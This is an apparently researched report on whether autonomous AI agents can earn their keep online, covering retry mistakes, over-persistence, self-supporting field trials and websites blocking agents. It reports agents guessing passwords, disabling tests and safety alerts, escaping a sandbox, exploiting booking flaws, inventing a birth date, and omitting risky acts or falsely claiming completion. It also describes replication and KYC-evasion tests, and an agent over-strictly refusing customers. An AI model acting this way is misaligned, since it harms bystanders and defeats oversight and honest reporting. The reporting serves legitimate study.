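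Defenders also rarely act together. A social network that closes 100 accounts doesn't usually tell a cloud company or a rival network, so copies removed from one site may still be active on another. The reply about survivors is therefore most convincing for activities like spam, where any site will do and a ten-cent account is useful within minutes. It is less convincing when a surviving copy needs a bank account, because the copy still has to find a person willing to open one.

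## Whether agents know when to stop trying

An agent that stops in time keeps its account and doesn't need a new identity. To know when to stop, it has to work out what each failure means. If a server is busy, the agent should wait and try again. If someone has refused it, more attempts of the same kind will add to its record. If it can't tell whether an action went through, it should find out before repeating it. Current models handle clear error messages well, but they make more mistakes when the result is uncertain, and many keep trying long after they have enough evidence that they are stuck.

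### When a payment times out

Suppose an agent pays $150 for server time and the connection times out before any reply arrives. Three different things could have happened:

| What happened | What the payment history shows | If the agent pays again | If it pays again with the original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | No payment | One payment | One payment |
| The payment went through but the reply got lost | One payment | Two payments | One payment |
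| The request is still on its way | No payment yet | Two payments | One payment |

An agent that pays twice by card may get a refund, but if it pays twice in crypto, only the recipient can return the money. For an agent that spends $15 a day, a duplicate payment of $150 uses up ten days of funds.

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with its request. The payment company stores the label along with the result. If the same label arrives again, the company returns the stored result instead of taking more money. The agent has to send the key with its first attempt and reuse it exactly. Stripe, for example, rejects a repeated key if the payment details have changed, according to Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

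Many services don't accept keys, so an agent might check the payment history instead. Li proves that this can't always work. Suppose an agent checks for ten minutes and pays again if it finds no payment. If the original request arrives after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same history as it would if the request had been lost, so it pays twice. Waiting longer solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest time a request can take, and few services publish that.

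### How often agents repeat themselves

Li built Limbo to measure how often agents make this mistake. It simulates six services, including billing, email and social media, interrupts an agent's requests in various ways, and records every action that takes effect. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in all.

When an action had gone through but the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. When the original request took effect 90 seconds late, the same models produced duplicates 56% of the time. The rate was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

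Some agents waited before repeating a late request, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still produced a duplicate. Most of them were waiting for the service's records to update and didn't account for the possibility that the first request hadn't arrived yet.

Giving agents a way to check whether an action went through can even lead to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could check but couldn't safely repeat, but only 13% of those they had no way to check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, whom an unattended agent doesn't have. In a separate test where Li made the operator stop answering, the duplicate rate hardly changed (26%, against 28%), though the agents may have left some of their work undone.

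Keys helped far more. When Li changed the rules so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate after late requests fell from 61% to 9%. Agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key, and from two repeats in which the agent made up a new key.

Agents also rarely notice the mistake. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. An unattended agent that relies on its own tally of its spending could run out of money unexpectedly.

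The agents also didn't take more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an uncertain result, they repeated an action without checking 9.6% of the time if it was irreversible, such as sending an email, and 6.3% of the time if it was reversible. That difference could be due to chance, but a careful agent would do this clearly less often with irreversible actions.

Limbo also told agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after late requests rose from 58% to 71%, so the main results probably understate how often agents with ordinary instructions create duplicates.

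### When a retry is justified

An agent that retries carelessly can still get lucky, because the original request may really have got lost. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore judge the decision separately from its outcome. They consider a retry justified if

$$\text{a valid key protects it}\quad\text{or}\quad \text{every } w \in W \text{ is safe}$$

$W$ is the set of situations that fit everything the agent has seen. A situation is safe if the original attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. After a timeout and an empty payment history, $W$ still includes a situation in which the payment is still being processed, so a retry without a key isn't justified.

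RetryBench uses four software tasks: starting an automated build, reporting an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions and worked out the outcome of each in all three situations in the table above. A retry without a valid key causes a duplicate in two of the situations. Leaving the matter open avoids duplicates, but in the third situation the task remains undone.

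In one study, the prompts explained how keys work and supplied a valid one. Some prompts also displayed a decoy, a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no decoy, and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the decoy an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key 10 times, chose the decoy 11 times and left the task unfinished 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions under every wording.

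Terra was less careful in the other study, where the prompts didn't offer a key or explain that a check might miss a delayed action. In one version, it chose to retry in 139 of 144 decisions when "retry" came later in the list of options, and in 38 of 48 when it came first. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as errors because the prompt left out so much information. But real websites often leave out just as much, so I expect Terra's perfect score to hold up better on a well-documented payment service than on a landlord's booking form.

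Sol's perfect score on RetryBench also seems inconsistent with its 65% duplicate rate in Limbo. One reason for the difference is that most of Limbo's actions don't accept keys. Another is that RetryBench tests a single decision, while an agent in Limbo can make up to 40 tool calls. The agent may sensibly decide not to repeat a request at first, then repeat it a few steps later.

### Software that checks first

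Developers can also build the check into the software around the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has taken effect before it allows a retry, and attaches a key to each attempt. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a task that involved sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on one that involved recording an invoice.

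Those gains are probably larger than most developers would see. The study used one small model with 25 runs per setting, and the prompt for the comparison agent told it to retry without checking. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, producing duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with the wrapper's 28%.

Li tried a similar check on stronger models and found almost no benefit, because these models already check on their own. Claude Opus 5.5 produced duplicates in 23% of faulty episodes with or without it. GPT-6 Sol did worse with a more elaborate version, which told it that the software would verify any retry. The model therefore asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

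Software that retried automatically was worse than no help at all, cutting the share of faulty episodes in which agents did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. It repeated actions before the model received any sign of a failure. A developer who leaves such retries switched on can therefore cause an agent to repeat actions that the model would not have repeated itself.

### What a failed attempt leaves in the context

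Yang uses the term context contamination for the harm that an old failure in the context does to the next attempt, and traces it to single tool calls. An attempt consists of $T$ tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ on every later one. The chances that a first and a later attempt succeed are

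$$p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

Yang assumes that the coding agent from the earlier example makes eight calls per attempt. Under that assumption, its error rate per call rises sevenfold after a failure, from 3.4% to 23.9%, though hard problems could again explain much of the increase.

Yang recommends clearing the context before each retry. This always helps in the model, but only because Yang assumes that old failures do harm. It would be risky for an agent that handles real money. If clearing the context also removes the idempotency key, the agent will send the next request under a new key and may pay twice. It is safer to keep the kind of record that Lobstar Wilde lacked, including keys and failed attempts, and to clear everything else.

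### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Coding agents often keep trying when they can't get further without outside help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-persistence and measures it by adding obstacles to software repairs that agents could otherwise complete. In one example, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a file that only an administrator could change. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence to show this, but it used all its remaining steps trying to edit the file, trying to gain administrator rights and disabling the failing test.

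The researchers used 102 repair tasks and twelve obstacles, some permanent and some that cleared after a retry or two. They ran eight models 19,371 times, with a limit of 80 steps per run. For each permanent obstacle, they defined in advance what evidence would show an agent that it was stuck. The table compares runs with permanent obstacles before and after the researchers gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions for using it.

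| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the agent had enough evidence | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up all the steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Agents mostly had enough evidence to stop but kept trying. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected, such as an attempt to guess an administrator's password, came after the agent had that evidence.

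GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never used up their steps, and they made about 10 or 11 further calls without the tool. Kimi K2.5 often used up its steps, but the tool reduced the rate at which this happened by 73 percentage points.

An unattended agent has nobody to hand a problem to, but some of the benefit of a handover option may come from making it acceptable to stop. Chen and colleagues let agents end a run by admitting that they couldn't verify their work, yet many agents kept going until they had an explicit way to hand it over. A tool that records "blocked" and moves the agent on to another job might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test one.

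Agents can also fail by stopping too early. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents asked for help and submitted no repair, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were Terra's, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%.

These tests took place in a sandbox, where extra calls did little harm. If a quarter of an agent's calls were attempts that a website could see, and each attempt carried a 5% risk of a ban, the agent would have about a 61% chance of still having its account after 39 pointless calls, compared with 95% after four.

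### Treating a refusal as an obstacle

When a website refuses a request, an agent may look for another way in. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated harmless errors such as missing files and rate limits. In 65% of 2,000 runs with errors, the agents did something the researchers rated a medium or high safety risk, such as contacting strangers or getting around access controls. The agents left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports.

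The harness strongly affected how agents responded to a rate limit. With GPT-5, the researchers flagged attempts or plans to get around the limit in 17 of 18 runs on one harness and 2 of 18 on another. In Limbo, by contrast, clear errors such as rate limits and outages led to duplicate actions in 0.4% of episodes. An agent can therefore avoid repeating an action and still respond badly to a refusal.

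Companies have seen the same behaviour in their own agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got out of the sandbox after about an hour and posted its results publicly. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, on thezvi, explains that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and the model applied this to its sandbox too.

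The behaviour also occurs outside laboratories. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, from August 2026, describes an Australian man who asked an assistant to get him into a full gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and later used another to remove a stranger from the waiting list. As a case for persistence, the article also reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. But failed ideas in mathematics don't lead to penalties such as account closure.

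### Whether persistence pays

Persistence can also get an agent banned. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their study, an agent looked for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. It guessed other addresses, searched until search engines temporarily blocked it, and then read every text file in the researcher's public code. One file was a well-known safety test containing requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the university's campus security eventually became involved.

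The longer an agent keeps trying to get around a block, the more likely it is to succeed, but also the more likely it is to be banned. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of working, and that each failure has a 5% chance of closing the account. An agent that gives up after three attempts gets through 6% of the time and loses its account 14% of the time. One that keeps trying until it either gets through or loses its account gets through 29% of the time and loses its account 71% of the time. Continuing is a bad choice for an agent with one valuable account, but it could make sense for a spammer who can buy more accounts for ten cents each.

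The balance changes if nobody notices the failures. A login page counts failed attempts immediately, but Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. An agent may even interfere with the systems that would catch it. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that switched off automatic alerts. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

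These incidents support the price view where an agent can get past an obstacle by finding a flaw in someone's software, since an agent that keeps looking may find one before anyone reacts. They are much weaker evidence about banks, because none of them shows an agent opening an account without a person's identity documents, and the agents were using computers and models that somebody else paid for. OpenAI was also able to pause the long-running model, which stopped all its work, including the work that had broken no rules.

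## How agents fared when left to support themselves

An agent that pays its own bills has to keep earning while it looks for a way past an obstacle. In sandbox tests, models can do many of the tasks this requires, such as renting a server or sending a crypto payment. In the main field trials, no agent has clearly covered its own costs, even though the organisers supplied much of the money and many of the accounts. Penalties explain some of these failures, but a shortage of customers seems to explain more.

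### What a good sandbox score means

AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI divides them into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running without humans regaining control. It wrote 20 groups of tasks and simulated many of the outside services for safety. In one group, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account, which involves simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a fake identity card and a matching selfie.

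Black, Stickland and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when they used only the hardest versions.

Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so it doesn't account for penalties after failed attempts. An agent that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. A 5% risk of a ban after each failure lowers that chance to 43%, a 20% risk lowers it to 26%, and a certain ban lowers it to 7%. A real cloud company might also notice that a second application uses the same phone number as the first.

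Every model failed the KYC task. Many tried to draw an identity card from basic shapes, and the results looked nothing like a real one. AISI expected better image generators to raise the scores soon, and they probably have. But a convincing picture may not be enough to fool a real bank, which can compare the details on a card with official records.

Scores on the other tasks rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. A real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

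AISI judged that models were unlikely to manage this outside a controlled environment, because its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. Some scores may also be too low, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. The results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But some gaps have lasted longer than expected. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's most powerful models taking so long to pick out the odd shape that the test expired.

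### Twelve weeks on the open internet

Agents in the OpenLife experiment faced real versions of these problems. Masumori and colleagues started the first agent, sami, in late March 2026 and added five more. Two of the six ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran locally. None had an assigned job. After three days, sami, posting as sami openlife, described its terms in *$600 to Live*. It had $600 to last thirty days and would be shut down when the money ran out.

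At first the harness woke sami every five minutes, even at night, and each waking cost a few cents. Until the researchers lengthened the interval, sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep without doing anything useful.

No agent earned enough to support itself before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day.

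The agents had trouble with sign-up forms, phone verification, CAPTCHAs and logins that stopped working. Their bulk posts drew little response, and someone dismissed them as "slop". Sami's blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) lists five places where Sami tried to find readers or work. All five had failed within about 40 days.

| Platform | What happened, by sami's account | Kind of failure |
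|---|---|---|
| dev.to, a site for programmers' articles | Ban after about 30 days of regular posts | Loss of identity |
| Zenn, a Japanese equivalent | Suspension | Loss of identity |
| Qiita, another Japanese equivalent | Rate limits that made posting impractical | Delay |
| NEAR Agent Market | Rejection of every bid for a job | No buyer |
| ClawGig | No jobs | No buyer |

Penalties therefore account for three of the five failures, all on sites that publish articles. The two marketplaces where sami could have sold its work directly didn't ban it, but they had no work for it. Sami never learned why it lost the two accounts, so it couldn't correct whatever it had done wrong.

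The post is an AI model's description of its own history, and its arithmetic is unreliable. It gives a budget of $30 a day, twice the allowance in the researchers' paper. The total of $2,370 equals 79 days at $30, yet sami (2026), in *The paper got rejected*, gives the same total for day 75. The figure is probably a miscalculation, not a record of spending. The lost accounts are easier to believe because Masumori and colleagues also mention blocked ways of earning money and repeated login failures.

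### How the OpenLife agents adapted

The agents moved from bulk posts to writing that only they could produce, from general platforms to ones that suited them better, and from broadcasting to building relationships. This is roughly what the price view predicts of an agent that notices a method no longer works, although the agents changed only after many of their posts had gone unanswered.

The agents also learned to be careful with strangers. One agent, liv, accepted an API key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. This did no serious harm, but the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. When one of them discovered that a freelance job marketplace was a scam, it warned the others so they didn't have to find out for themselves. Sharing warnings gives a group of agents some of the advantage that email providers and landlords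 get from sharing complaints.

Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book, *Living AI*, and put it on sale. A stranger bought a copy for $5 on day 85. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income any of the agents earned on its own, outside the tasks researchers had assigned. Sami's blog also mentions $50 for building a bot in its second week. Both accounts could be true if someone on the team arranged that job.

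At $15 a day, $5 pays for eight hours. Sami would have to sell three copies a day to replace its allowance, and more if the sales platform took a commission.

### What held the OpenLife agents back

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The outside world offers agents almost no way to earn money, and the agents weren't good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned. They write that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding the problems whose solutions would keep it going. In late April the researchers removed instructions that discouraged the agents from acting for themselves. The agents then started far more conversations without a prompt, but they still couldn't cover their costs.

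The experiment can't show which reason mattered more because it had no control group, such as identical agents with verified accounts on every platform. The researchers also kept changing the software during the experiment, often because an agent had asked for something, and a seventh agent made some of those changes under human supervision. Without people to create their accounts and repair their failures, the agents would probably have lost more accounts and earned even less, so the results, if anything, overstate how well unattended agents would do.

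An exaggerated version of the story spread online in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from a thread on X that the researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, that five ran out of money, and that sami survived by freelancing. Enterprise DNA warned readers to check the original source. According to the paper, the researchers had not walked away, and all six agents, including sami, depended on an allowance from them.

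### Businesses that started with a bank account

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, comes closer to the comparison that OpenLife lacks, because the agents didn't have to open their own financial accounts. Three of the best current models each invented and ran five real online businesses. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave each business $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

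All 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Fable found customers, mainly for same-day funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but its five businesses spent about $1,710 and took in $698. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google's advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that 4% with the same number of clicks and the same average order, it would have taken in about $1,640, still slightly less than it spent, before any extra cost of filling the orders. Fable therefore needed cheaper advertising or higher prices as well as a more persuasive website.

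Penalties don't appear to have caused any of this. Faisal's account mentions no bans or frozen funds, and Andon Labs had already arranged a bank account. The trial suggests that access to a bank isn't enough, but it didn't test whether an agent can get an account by itself, so the barrier view could still be right that it can't. Three days is also a short time for a new business to become profitable, and too short for most card disputes to arrive.

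The agents did run into some requirements written for human users, and they handled them differently. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. Fable wouldn't enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice invented one. A form that accepts any birth date without verification therefore mainly blocks honest agents, whereas a bank that checks the date against a passport would block dishonest ones too.

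The rules allowed no human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It came first because it spent very little, about $65 per business on advertising.

Astra lost almost nothing by abstaining, like the cautious agent in Liaw and Plaut's model, but only because the results exclude the cost of running the AI models. All three would have done worse if that cost had been included.

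### Shops with people behind the counter

Running a shop for friendly customers is easier. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. Claudius lost money in the first phase, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the second phase, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 and had better tools for checking costs and suppliers, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

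Most of Claudius's mistakes were errors of judgement. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for a large onion delivery months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic also gave Claudius another agent as a manager. The manager cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager. Because both agents ran on the same model, they shared many weaknesses, much like the attempts with a shared blind spot modeled earlier. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times before replying to a customer, helped most.

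The set-up protected Claudius from almost every penalty described in this report. A human checked each purchase before payment, so Claudius couldn't empty its account by paying the wrong supplier. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued Claudius from trouble with customers. Anthropic says the agents needed "a great deal of human support". The customers also kept coming back after Claudius had treated them badly or confused them, partly because they enjoyed testing it, whereas a landlord who received the same messages would probably have stopped replying.

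Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were less friendly customers and did more damage. When they tried the machine, they talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This loss came from the agent's own decisions, not from a penalty imposed by a bank or platform.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. The shop was still losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot. In August, Luna decided to fire a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). An unattended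 agent would have had to remember its own rules and handle any legal complaint itself.

### Agents that look for work by themselves

In other projects, agents have to pay for their own computing from the start. *Automaton* is a free software project whose developers advertise it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence" and copy itself without needing a human. They argue that today's best models can think for themselves but can't buy a $5 server. Their description gives no evidence that an agent has supported itself using the software.

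In Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent on Conway Cloud, the hosting service associated with Automaton, reports about $7.61 in credit after more than 230 hours of running. The balance alone doesn't show whether the agent was covering its costs. If it had started with $10, it would have used about 25 cents a day and could last another month at that rate, whereas with $100 it would have less than a day left.

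iLands runs a much larger trial. It is a platform where agents make things, offer services and try to earn the computing they use. Smith (2026) shared a statement from its founder, Kaixin Tang, with some figures. In September 2026 more than 27,000 agents lived there. Each started with 3,000 to 10,000 of the platform's tokens, where 1,000 tokens stand for about $1 of computing, and used about 230 tokens a day on average. An average agent without any income would therefore last between 13 and 43 days.

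Only 173 agents, well under 1%, had run out of tokens. This is weak evidence that agents could support themselves, because Tang adds that the company was covering much of the cost so that they had "room to grow". Many agents may also have been too new to have used up their starting balance. An agent that runs out of tokens on iLands enters a state from which it can recover.

Many of these agents email strangers to ask for work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Tangermann's publication received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One came from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. A service it advertised had attracted no orders in 26 days. Its pitch to one publication had bounced, and it didn't write to another because that publication refuses AI-written articles.

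Yun's restraint didn't help it much, because other agents were writing too. At least six iLands agents contacted Smith within two days, and Smith complained that the emails broke US rules on commercial messages. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) treats the whole campaign as spam. Each agent may have sent a person only one polite email, but the recipients judged them as a group. This is a milder version of what happened at curl, where careful strangers also lost their chance because of a flood of bad reports.

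A few agents did find customers. An agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who posted the email on X, where it got more than a million views. One reader wrote to Pip and commissioned an article for $8 (Bronsdon, 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*). At the average iLands rate of 23 cents a day, $8 covers about 35 days, so an agent could survive on about ten such commissions a year. This would support the price view if 23 cents were close to the agent's real cost, but it probably isn't, because the company pays much of the bill.

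Pip also got its customer through publicity, much as Lobstar Wilde recovered thanks to people who had heard about its mistake. By 23 October, iLands had 77,508 active agents, and it advertises successes such as a $100 licence for two songs and a novel's first paying reader. For 1,000 of the agents to each get one $8 commission a month, strangers would have to spend $96,000 a year on their work, and most of those strangers would no longer be surprised to get an email from an AI agent.

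## Whether websites and banks are shutting agents out

In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that shops, books and handles accounts for its user. By mid-October, several large companies were blocking Muse and similar agents, including OpenAI's Dots. Other companies were building separate access for agents that could show whom they worked for. Both changes make it harder for an agent that works for nobody to reach customers or use websites.

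### Who blocks agents

The confirmed blocks are mostly in shopping, travel and banking. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a Verge report that covers many of them. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) cover more banks.

| Company | What it blocks |
|---|---|
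| Amazon | Shopping by Muse |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents that book tickets for customers |
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data licensing programme |
| JPMorgan Chase | All outside agents in retail customers' accounts |
| Charles Schwab | Agents that use a customer's password to move money |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo | Outside agents in customers' accounts |

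Users have also reported that Grok, Dots and an agent from the startup Instinct can't use Amazon, and that Cars.com and Amtrak have stopped working with agents they used to accept. These reports don't show whether the companies meant to block the agents.

Schwab has explained its reasons in the most detail. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, on customers who give Muse their passwords. Wurster said neither Schwab nor the customer can control what Muse then does: "something could go wrong and who's liable?" A customer who mistypes a transfer is clearly at fault, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the customer, the bank and the agent's maker can blame one another.

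The number of times Schwab blocked the big agents each week was still only "in the tens and twenties." Wurster takes this to mean that customers aren't willing to hand over their accounts. But Schwab can count only the agents it catches, and Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that banks find it hard to tell an agent from a customer. If Schwab catches one in ten, 20 blocks a week would mean 200 attempts.

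Amazon and JPMorgan turn away agents even when they can pay in stablecoins, as Daodu (2026) points out in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*. A crypto wallet lets an agent pay for an order without showing the company who is responsible for it.

### Blocks that nobody intended

Companies don't always mean to block agents. Some blocks are manual or made for security reasons, but others happen because a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk (Parvez, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, 2026). Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners, yet its site has stopped agents with tests to check that visitors are human, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article.

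An agent may see the same error page whether an anti-bot system has blocked it by mistake or the company has banned agents. It should respond differently to each, because it may get in later after a mistaken block, but trying again despite a ban breaks the company's rules and could put the user's account at risk.

The agent can't always look up the rule either. Websites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to list which programs may visit which pages. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon couldn't use this file against Muse because there was no program name to put in it. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead, so an agent that checked only robots.txt would have found nothing to stop it.

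Most organisations seem to have made no decision about agents. *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes a scan of more than 1,500 organisations with software that imitated popular assistants and openly identified itself. By 23 October, 94% of the sites had no way to accept a connection from an agent, and 26% blocked agents that declared themselves. At least 68% therefore offered agents no connection but didn't block them. An agent can still use these sites through an ordinary browser, though it will have trouble with forms and error messages. Ginzburg runs Encore AI, which sells agents to businesses. The scan covered only public pages, so it can't show what happens after a login.

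### Ways in for agents with a known user

Some companies block agents from their ordinary websites but offer another route. Yelp admits agents that pay. Schwab plans to let customers' AI models check balances and do research, but not move money. The models would connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside tools and data. According to IBTimes UK, other banks are also exploring read-only connections.

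Some of these connections were available before Muse. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* reports that ChatGPT Pro subscribers have been able to link their bank accounts through the data company Plaid since May 2026, so that the chatbot can answer questions about their finances. An agent with read-only access cannot send money to the wrong person, however many mistakes it makes, so a bank has less reason to punish its failures.

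Retailers have taken different positions on shopping agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, has opened those stores to agents. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare have also added WebMCP to their products. WebMCP gives an agent a structured list of the actions available on a web page, so the agent doesn't have to work out where to click. An agent that could see the required format for a card's expiry date wouldn't need to try three different formats.

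The broadest attempt at a shared way for agents to use companies' services is the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, announced it on 6 October with partners including Walmart, Stripe and Shopify. The project's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes the current choice as "all or nothing": either the company blocks the agent, or the agent logs in as the user and can do anything the user can. Under the protocol, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

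Version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol followed on 13 November. Park's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had become design partners and that Muse now looks for the protocol on every site it visits. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined at launch. By November, OpenAI's logo appeared among those of the partners.

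Actual use is well behind those numbers. Sierra says every Shopify store now publishes the necessary file automatically. When Park checked three of the stores and Mercury, a company that offers online banking, all four files were for version 0.4, which doesn't work with version 1.0. Mercury lets agents check balances and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but is still developing a way to make a purchase within the conversation. Synchrony, a consumer finance company that Sierra also lists as a user, is only exploring what it might offer.

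Payment networks have their own schemes for identified agents, including a shared framework that Visa and Mastercard launched with Ant International. Visa also runs the Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), in which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can check who sent them. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, calls TAP a rival and notes that Stripe and Shopify already support it. A shop could reasonably want both TAP and Poppy, because TAP proves which agent is visiting, while Poppy deals with what the customer has allowed it to do (poppy.md, *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, 2026).

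### How an agent proves whom it acts for

Suppose that a user asks an agent to change a hotel booking. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes software for both the agent and the company, based on the October draft. The exchange goes roughly like this:

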